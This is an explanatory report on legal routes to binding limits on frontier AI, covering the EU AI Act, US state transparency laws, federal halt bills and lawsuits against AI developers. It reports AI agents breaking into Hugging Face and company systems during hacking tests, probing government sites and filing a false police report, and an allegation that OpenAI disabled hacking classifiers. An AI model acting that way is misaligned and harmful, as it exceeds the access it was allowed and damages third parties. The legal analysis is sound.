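# Courts, advisory bodies and treaties as forums for binding limits on frontier AI

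## What a binding limit is, and what limits exist today

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. A handful of companies do that work, most of them American or Chinese. During 2026 legislators, researchers and several of the companies' chief executives argued that the work should slow down or stop, but disagreed about who could make that happen. A judge might issue an order, the International Court of Justice might declare what states owe one another, a panel of experts might advise, or governments might negotiate a treaty. The word "forum" covers all of these and means an institution with a procedure for deciding whether a limit applies.

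A binding limit is a restriction that those subject to it have a legal duty to obey, whether or not they agree with it at the time. For example, a state that has joined a treaty must comply until it lawfully withdraws, even if a new government regrets joining. A company that suspends a training run because the results worry its engineers is not under a binding limit, since it can resume whenever it chooses.

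### What could be limited

Limits are easiest to write for training, because a developer can estimate before a run how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it will use. A law can therefore set a compute threshold and forbid any run above it. Existing thresholds impose duties on developers but do not cap training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Compute is only a proxy for a model's abilities, however. Better training techniques can produce the same abilities with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold can miss models with abilities it would once have covered.

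A limit on capability addresses what people fear more directly, but it is harder to apply. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. The bill uses different criteria, which, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), include the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorization, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. Existing systems arguably meet some of these criteria individually, so the bill's scope would depend heavily on how many a model has to meet. Timing is also a problem, because a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it.

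Other proposals concern "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems direct AI research and design more capable AI systems. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban it. Representative Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would only add disclosure and audit requirements for it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Either rule would govern work inside a company rather than products sold or shipped across a border, so an enforcer would need access to the company's internal records.

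The remaining step is release, which is the most visible and the one where most existing law applies. But a rule on release doesn't cover the weeks or months beforehand when companies test their models and use them internally, and a model can do damage in that time.

### Who would have to obey, and why

A limit on frontier AI would apply to a few companies and the states that host them. The companies are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Companies and states are subject to different kinds of law.

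A state can make law for the people, companies and property in its territory without any company's agreement. If a company breaks the law, officials can fine it, a judge can order it to stop, and the state can enforce both against its offices, bank accounts and data centers. International law has no comparable legislature. Its rules come mainly from treaties, which bind the states that have joined them, and from custom, the settled practice that states follow because they regard it as law. These rules rarely bind companies directly. A treaty that capped training runs would oblige the United States to make OpenAI comply and China to make DeepSeek comply, and each country would apply the cap through its own statutes and regulators.

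Every forum therefore raises three questions: whom can it bind, what gives it the right to decide, and would anyone obey? A good answer to one does not answer the others, as an episode in June 2026 illustrates. On Friday 12 June the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive suspending access to two newly launched models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding and objected that the same standard, applied across the industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reported that the company then disabled both models for every user.

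The directive could clearly bind Anthropic because it is an American company, and Anthropic complied at once. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) described the controls as the government's most significant step to date to restrict access to the most advanced models. The government's authority to issue the directive is much less clear. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reported that the directive cited national security authorities, but that Anthropic said the letter did not explain the concern in detail and officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a way around the model's safeguards. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July, still without an explanation. The directive restricted only access,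 and nothing in its reported terms kept Anthropic from training a successor.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The events that brought the question to courts and governments began a month later, in July, when OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. The test used a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic reported similar incidents, and on 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace so that safety research could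 catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the idea. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and in September the Associated Press reported a wider halt after OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The companies set the terms of these pauses and could end them when they chose. Plaintiffs have meanwhile asked American courts to order a stop, and the US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk.

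### The European Union

The European Commission has the strongest standing powers over frontier models. The AI Act of 2024 grants these powers, and the Commission has been able to use them against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under the Act, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

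The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, begins enforcement by asking for documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The European Commission's *Article 93* then allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its obligations, mitigate a risk where the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives the same ceiling for inadequate safety precautions.

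So far the Commission has publicly taken only the first step, which is to request information. The first requests went out in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. More than thirty companies received questions about copyright and training data, and a separate set covered safety, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

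Whether the Act covers model development is disputed. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model goes on the market, and the summer's break-ins happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, conclude that the rules leave Europeans "unprotected" in that phase. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, answers that the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports both positions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* cites an unnamed Commission official with a slightly different position, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable once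 a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. No court has yet ruled on that reading. Even if it holds, it would let the Commission act against a developer after something has gone wrong, but not forbid the training run.

Enforcement is also limited in practice. The AI Office has about 125 staff, and the EU took months to get a model from Anthropic's Mythos line for testing after the American export control orders. Even the Commission's strongest sanction, exclusion from the European market, leaves a company free to keep building elsewhere.

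China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) similarly govern services offered to the public in China and exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public.

### The American states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, but each developer decides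 how strict its framework is.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, though it allows only 72 hours for reporting a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 is similar. These measures regulate how a company documents, checks and manages risk. They do not cap training, so a developer that complies may build as powerful a model as it can afford.

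It is uncertain how long state rules of this kind will survive. Only valid federal law can override, or preempt, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some of these laws as preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these moves is a statute, and EPIC, a privacy organisation, maintains that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state law. Pressure can still lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its broad AI law in May,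 before any court had decided the suits that xAI and the Justice Department brought over it.

### Washington

Congress had passed no statute on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, when AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described a range of bills and drafts with no consensus on which ideas could become law. The executive branch relies on older powers, above all export control. It used those powers to issue the June directive and the American rules that come closest to restricting training, which limit Chinese developers' access to chips. Under these rules, the Commerce Department licenses sales of advanced chips to China, and in November 2026 it moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centers.

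The US federal government has opted for a pledge from American AI developers. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (An executive order of the same day tells agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, so the title refers to advanced AI in general.) The one-page text calls for controls on what models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of these measures. It does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the event without signing, according to Hindustan Times'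 *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The text allows that its measures may later become law.

Several proposals would go further and let somebody order a halt. Besides the bills already mentioned, they include a draft that Anthropic has circulated in Congress and the bipartisan SAFE AI Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the draft, and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) gives only the main points of the Act.

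| Proposal | Who could order a halt | On what condition | What would stop | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, deployment or internal use | Crowell & Moring |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident outside structured testing | Operation of the system | Broadband Breakfast |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from listed causes | Release or use | Baker Botts |
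| SAFE AI Act (outline) | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger | Dangerous models | Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by the statute itself | None; the pause lasts until a federal safety agency exists | Advanced AI development, and any release of superintelligence | Crowell & Moring |

A bill's wording can determine whether it covers a particular incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, carries penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might well not have covered the breach, which began inside a test of an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would cover internal use and could have applied if the Secretary of Commerce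 had found the risk catastrophic and imminent.

Democrats, who have promised to regulate AI, take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Lau and colleagues put their margins at at least 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. Both fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, so a binding federal limit would need either his signature or a substantial number of Republican votes.

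## The lawsuits that ask American courts to stop frontier AI development

None of these bills is law yet, and some people have gone to court instead of waiting. They want an injunction, a court order that requires or forbids an action and is backed by punishment for contempt. By mid-November 2026, no court had issued one against the development of a frontier model. Federal judges had dismissed the two earliest cases, and the suits filed since June 2026 were still at an early stage.

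A plaintiff needs standing, meaning a personal stake in the dispute that the court recognizes, and must then show that the defendant is breaking an existing law. Lack of standing ended the more important of the federal cases. The plaintiffs of 2026 have mostly found ways around that problem, but they now struggle to show a violation, because no American statute forbids building a more capable model.

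### Two dismissals in federal court

The plaintiffs in *Cousart v. OpenAI* sued in the federal court for Northern California, mainly over the personal data OpenAI had used to train its models, but their complaint also included long warnings about what AI might do to humanity. The judge dismissed the complaint on 24 May 2024. He accepted that AI might raise grave concerns for society, but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". A federal judge in Hawaii quoted that remark in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a ruling that explains at some length why a private person can't easily sue to restrain an AI company.

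Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate who lives in Hawaii, filed that suit in May 2025 and represented himself. He brought five claims under state law: public nuisance, breach of the public trust in natural resources, and three claims about defective design and missing warnings. He asked the court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company could demonstrate comprehensive safety measures. Such an order would still have let OpenAI train any model in California. Hunt wrote in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he was not comfortable leaving such important decisions to a president and a Congress that had done nothing to regulate AI.

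The judge dismissed the case on 17 September 2025 for lack of standing. Article III of the Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court has read those words to require an injury that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent. The injury must also be traceable to the defendant's conduct, and a ruling for the plaintiff must be likely to remedy it.

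Hunt's first problem was showing an injury. Because he sought an injunction against future harm, that harm had to be "certainly impending". The judge emphasised the hedges in his complaint: professional jobs "could" disappear, AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and they had the "potential" to worsen inequality. She found that each of these harms depended on a long chain of possibilities.

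He also described risks to Hawaii's economy, culture and democracy without showing how they would affect him differently from his neighbours. His years of work on AI policy didn't help, because federal courts don't accept expertise as a substitute for a personal stake. The judge cited a 1988 ruling in which an appeals court rejected one litigant's "computer expertise" on the same ground.

The ruling does not bar every suit over a catastrophe that would harm everybody. Hunt wrote mostly about jobs, tourism and language, and many people can share a concrete injury, as the victims of an oil spill do. Death is concrete and personal. A plaintiff who pleaded the risk of dying in an AI disaster would have more trouble proving imminence, which requires showing that the disaster was close and not merely possible.

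OpenAI also argued that an order against it would not remedy the harm, because competitors with similar systems would continue to operate in Hawaii. Hunt replied that OpenAI dominated the market, and he cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*. In that 2007 case, the Supreme Court let a state challenge federal inaction on greenhouse gases even though it was unclear how far the missing rules would reduce global warming. The judge sided with OpenAI, writing that Congress had expressly authorised the kind of challenge Massachusetts brought and that Hunt was not asserting any such right. Congress could therefore relax this part of the standing test for AI cases by statute, but it could not remove the requirement of a concrete injury.

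She gave Hunt until 8 October 2025 to amend the complaint to allege a stronger injury, except on the public trust claim. She dismissed that claim permanently because the public trust doctrine imposes duties on the State of Hawaii, not on private companies. She did not decide OpenAI's argument that the case raised a political question.

### Attorneys general

Article III does not bind state courts. Hunt had cited Hawaii Supreme Court decisions that he considered more favorable to plaintiffs with expertise, but the judge answered that anyone who sues in federal court must meet the stricter federal test. Later plaintiffs had good reason to avoid that test, and Florida and the nonprofit groups that have sued in California all chose state courts and state law.

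Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the first of these lawsuits on 1 June 2026. He sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, in the circuit court for Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) rests on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on public nuisance. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Uthmeier claims that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide.

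He did not have to show that ChatGPT had harmed him, because an attorney general sues on behalf of the public and the Florida statute authorises him to enforce it once he determines that an action serves the public interest. The question that ended Hunt's case therefore hardly arises when a state sues under its own consumer law.

Uthmeier also tried to keep the case in state court. A defendant can usually move a lawsuit to federal court if any claim in it arises under federal law, so the complaint disclaims every federal claim and states that it cites federal statutes only to emphasize public policy.

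Florida's suit originally concerned a product already on the market. In September the state also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

That request does not fit easily with the original claims. Uthmeier's evidence in June was about what ChatGPT told people and how OpenAI advertised it. A judge could remedy those wrongs with warnings, age checks or different marketing. To get an order that covers the training of new models, Florida has to argue that the training is itself an unfair practice or creates a nuisance for Floridians. In June Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI's practices within Florida, but OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

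OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted policies for the entire industry and "not just one company". The pause may weaken Florida's claim that the case is urgent, because a judge has less reason to forbid what a company has already stopped doing. But judges are generally wary of that argument, since a defendant who stops voluntarily can start again once the case ends.

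In October a group of eight states sued OpenAI in courts across the country, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Hindustan Times reported that the states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. If there is no reliable way to ensure that, as other plaintiffs allege, the order would amount to a ban. Like Florida, these states would have to connect what a chatbot said to vulnerable people with the use of AI to design better AI. A court could find against OpenAI over the conversations without addressing the research.

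### Nonprofits and the Unfair Competition Law

Private plaintiffs lack an attorney general's powers and need a statute that lets them sue. California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is an unusually broad one. It lets courts enjoin unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including those a company only proposes to engage in. Until 2004, anybody could sue under it on behalf of the general public. California's voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property because of the practice.

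Advocacy groups seldom lose money directly to the companies they campaign against, but the California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that diverted staff time can count as lost money or property. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy that discouraged doctors in its network from referring patients to providers outside it. The association, which represents doctors, took staff off other work to help its members deal with the policy. To qualify, an organisation must have been responding to a threat to a genuine, existing mission, and it can't count what it spends on the lawsuit or on preparing for it.

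Federal law has moved in the other direction. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), which the judge in *Hunt* cited repeatedly, the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing for itself by spending money on research and advocacy against the defendant's conduct. The same spending can therefore give a group standing in San Francisco Superior Court but not in federal court. Moving the case to federal court would not help the companies much, because a federal judge who found no standing would have to send it back to the state court.

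Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. LASST does not claim that anyone hacked its own computers, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). It bases its standing on the staff and resources it spent dealing with the incident, as Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reported. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had indicated that it would not sue, and Nvidia had agreed to buy it, so LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided it was important that "somebody do it".

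LASST relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. Only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue under the act itself. LASST is neither, so it presents the hacking as an unlawful practice under the UCL. It also argues that OpenAI acted unfairly by making other people bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions.

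OpenAI might argue that its agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone at the company choosing to, and LASST expects this defence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars developers from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The section does not establish that OpenAI acted "knowingly". On that point, LASST alleges that in the test OpenAI disabled the classifiers that restrict hacking and then failed to supervise the agents carefully. A court could find this reckless and still doubt that it was knowing access.

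LASST seeks a modest order that would stop OpenAI's technology from accessing other people's computer systems without authorisation but still let OpenAI train any model it liked. A judge could grant it without ruling on the future of AI, because it would forbid only what the statute arguably forbids already. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

On 12 November, four other nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (SpaceX's AI division) in San Francisco Superior Court. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for them. They want an injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than the most capable ones the companies had on the day of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits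 on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop the companies from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems. Of all the suits, this one comes closest to a binding limit on frontier AI as a whole.

Suing five developers partly addresses the objection that Hunt could not answer, and it addresses OpenAI's complaint that Florida had singled it out. Chinese developers could still continue, as could any American company that the plaintiffs did not sue. An injunction might even suit a company that wants to slow down but fears doing so by agreement with its rivals, because stopping under a court order is much safer. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

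The four nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Whether that satisfies *Aetna* will depend on their records. Heat Initiative works on children's online safety and can plausibly say that AI took staff away from other projects. The Alliance for Secure AI has a harder case to make, because it was founded to work on AI and has to explain what that work displaced. LASST has a similar difficulty, because bringing lawsuits is a large part of what a legal advocacy group does and *Aetna* excludes the cost of the lawsuit itself. But the coalition probably needs only one plaintiff with a good record to get past this stage.

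The California Attorney General and the state's district attorneys can sue under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) on behalf of the people of California, even if they have lost nothing themselves. They did so in a case against a company that billed for magazine subscriptions. If the courts dismiss the nonprofits' suits for lack of standing, a public prosecutor could bring the same claims.

Meta declined to comment on the coalition's suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. No defendant had filed an answer by 13 November, and no court had ruled.

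### Is it unlawful to build a more capable model?

Even if the coalition has standing, it must name a law that the companies are breaking. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: recursive self-improvement, the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and the deployment of systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers or that can escape their developers' control. A statute prohibits hacking, but none prohibits developing superintelligence. The Sanders and Casar bill would do so if Congress passed it.

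The plaintiffs fill the gap with public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, such as health or safety. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property. To fit this definition, the coalition accuses the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. Normally a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured them in some special way. By pleading the nuisance as an unlawful business practice, the coalition can try to rely instead on the resources it has diverted.

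Lawyers have long disagreed about whether nuisance law should cover products. A California appeals court held in 2017 that paint manufacturers were liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes despite knowing it was dangerous. Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a narrower view in 2021 and threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids. The coalition benefits from suing in California, where a defendant's knowledge of the hazard counts heavily, and the executives themselves have provided much evidence of what they knew. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world".

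Nuisance law is harder to apply to a model that nobody has built, because the typical nuisance, like the smoke from a factory, already exists. Courts can also stop a nuisance before it starts, but they have traditionally wanted proof that the harm is highly probable. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order that closed a chemical waste landfill and made the operator remove the waste, although no disaster had yet occurred. Experts had testified that the ground, which lay above an old coal mine, could subside and that the chemicals could react and explode. One judge agreed with the result but thought the court's standard was too strict for extreme cases. He thought a court should be able to act against an uncertain harm if it could be devastating enough.

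Much of the coalition's case depends on which of these standards a California judge adopts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about one in four. That is well short of the high probability the traditional test requires, but under the more lenient test it would be an extraordinary risk to let a company take, because the possible outcomes include human extinction.

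But Amodei was estimating the future of AI in general. The plaintiffs want to stop particular companies from building their next models, and they will need evidence about those models. In Illinois the judges knew where the landfill was, what it contained and how it might explode. Nobody knows that much about a model before it is trained, and the plaintiffs use this uncertainty in their argument. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* quotes the complaint's allegation that the companies' systems are "black boxes" that their developers do not fully understand. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports the plaintiffs' further allegation that no reliable method of controlling the systems exists. The uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it is weaker as proof that the next model will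 injure the public, because a judge who does not know what a system will do cannot know that it will do harm.

The UCL's ban on "unfair" practices might let the plaintiffs avoid nuisance law, since a practice can be unfair without breaking any other law. California's appeals courts disagree about how to judge unfairness when the plaintiff is not a competitor. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. In a frontier AI case, a trial judge using that test would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the possible benefits to medicine and the whole economy, which few judges would want to do. Other courts require a link to a policy that the legislature has already declared.

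That makes SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, more useful to the plaintiffs than it first appears. In passing it, the legislature declared that catastrophic risk from frontier models is a matter of public concern. The companies would respond that the legislature considered that risk and chose disclosure over a freeze. But under California precedent, a statute blocks a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law only if it bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53's rules on how developers must document and manage risk do not amount to permission to train any model they choose.

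Plaintiffs could also try to use a breach of SB 53 as the unlawful practice. The UCL often allows this even where the other statute gives private parties no right to sue. SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue for its penalties, so the companies would argue that the legislature meant to bar anyone else from suing over a breach. If the court let the claim proceed, its order would have to match the breach, so a developer that had failed to publish its safety framework would have to publish it. If a developer's framework promised to halt training when a model reached some dangerous capability, a judge could in principle use SB 53 to enforce that promise, at least until the company replaced it with a looser one.

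Unlike Hunt, the 2026 plaintiffs can point to past incidents. The coalition cites the break-ins at Hugging Face and other companies, and alleges that AI agents also gained unauthorised access to government databases and filed a false report with the police in Philadelphia. If Hugging Face had sued in federal court, it could have shown an actual injury and traced it to OpenAI, so it would have had little trouble with the parts of the standing test that defeated Hunt. In the state cases, the plaintiffs use the intrusions as evidence of existing unlawful conduct, which also makes the executives' warnings harder to dismiss as speculation.

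The incidents support some of the requested orders much better than others. An intrusion into a computer system is good evidence that another is likely, and LASST asks only for an end to intrusions. The coalition has to argue from the same incidents to far larger catastrophes. It can say that a developer that cannot contain today's agents will not contain more capable ones, and that waiting for proof means waiting for the disaster. The plaintiffs make the second point in a press release reprinted by Orlando Advocate, which says they believe California law lets them seek a freeze now rather than after a mass casualty event. A judge may accept all of this and still prefer a narrower remedy. The known break-ins at companies happened during tests of hacking ability, and an order to isolate such tests properly would address the wrong that the plaintiffs can prove. The plaintiffs would need to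 show why that is not enough before a judge would forbid the next model altogether.

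## What a court order could bind and how it would be enforced

A case of this size can take years, and the defendants could build several generations of models before it ends. To bind them before trial, the plaintiffs would need a preliminary injunction, which American courts treat as an exceptional remedy. A judge can grant one quickly on limited evidence, and it lasts until the trial is over.

### Winning an order before trial

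The federal test for a preliminary injunction comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the order would serve the public interest. In *Winter*, environmental groups had sued over the Navy's sonar training off southern California, which they believed injured whales and dolphins. The Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely and rejected the lower courts' standard, which required only a "possibility" of harm, as too lenient.

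That is a serious obstacle for anyone who fears an AI catastrophe. The harm must be likely to occur before the court can decide the case, so a one-in-four chance of disaster at some unknown date would probably not be enough. AI plaintiffs could point out that the Court considered the Navy's 40 years of training in those waters relevant, because the Navy was not starting an activity with "completely unknown effects on the environment". Training a new frontier model is arguably such an activity. But the remark concerned a statute that requires federal agencies to study environmental effects, and no such statute covers training a model.

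The Navy won mainly on the public interest. Senior officers had sworn that two of the trial judge's restrictions would undermine realistic training, and the Court deferred to them, though it added that military interests do not always prevail. AI companies can't claim that deference, but the government could file statements supporting them. Hindustan Times reported that the Trump administration has avoided large-scale regulation for fear of losing ground to China, and a judge would have to take a sworn statement of that concern seriously.

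California's state courts, where the nonprofits have sued, decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction by considering how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and whether refusing the order would do more harm than granting it. A strong case on one point can make up for a weaker case on the other, provided the plaintiff has some chance of winning. This favors people who allege a catastrophe, since human extinction outweighs anything a company could lose. Public prosecutors have a further advantage. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a public body will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, judges should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

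Even if the nonprofits met this test, they might not be able to afford the injunction. California requires a plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction to post security, from which the defendant can recover its losses if the order turns out to have been a mistake. Five AI companies could plausibly claim that a freeze would lose them billions of dollars. The judge sets the amount of the security and might keep it low, but no advocacy group could cover a realistic estimate of those losses. State prosecutors don't have to post security.

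### Who must obey, and what happens if they don't

Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal injunction binds the defendants, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone else who knows about the order and acts in concert with them. California judges follow much the same principle. A cloud provider that knowingly rented computers to a defendant for a forbidden training run would risk punishment, but a rival that continued its own research would not, even if it had read the order.

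The order must also state exactly what it forbids, because people can go to jail for disobeying it. A group of music publishers faced this requirement in March 2025, when they asked a federal judge to stop Anthropic from training its Claude models on their songs while their copyright suit continued. According to TechTarget's *Anthropic's early lawsuit win pushes courts forward on fair use*, Judge Eumi Lee found the details of their request "elusive and poorly defined". The publishers had listed 500 songs but called the list illustrative. She also worried that making Anthropic retrain released models could impose unforeseeable costs. Eight states want a court to require OpenAI's models to be "aligned with human values", but deciding whether a model meets that condition is much harder than listing songs.

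A defendant who disobeys a court order is in contempt. Federal judges can set daily fines as high as they think necessary to secure obedience. California's penalties for contempt are small, at up to $1,000 and five days in jail for each act. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law, public prosecutors can also collect up to $6,000 for each day of an intentional violation. That is about $2.2 million a year, far less than a frontier training run costs. The threat of jail for executives probably matters more, and an appeals court can refuse to hear an appeal from a company that is defying the order it wants overturned. But any ambiguity in the order helps the company, because California treats contempt as close to a crime and requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant knew about a clear order, could have obeyed it and chose not to.

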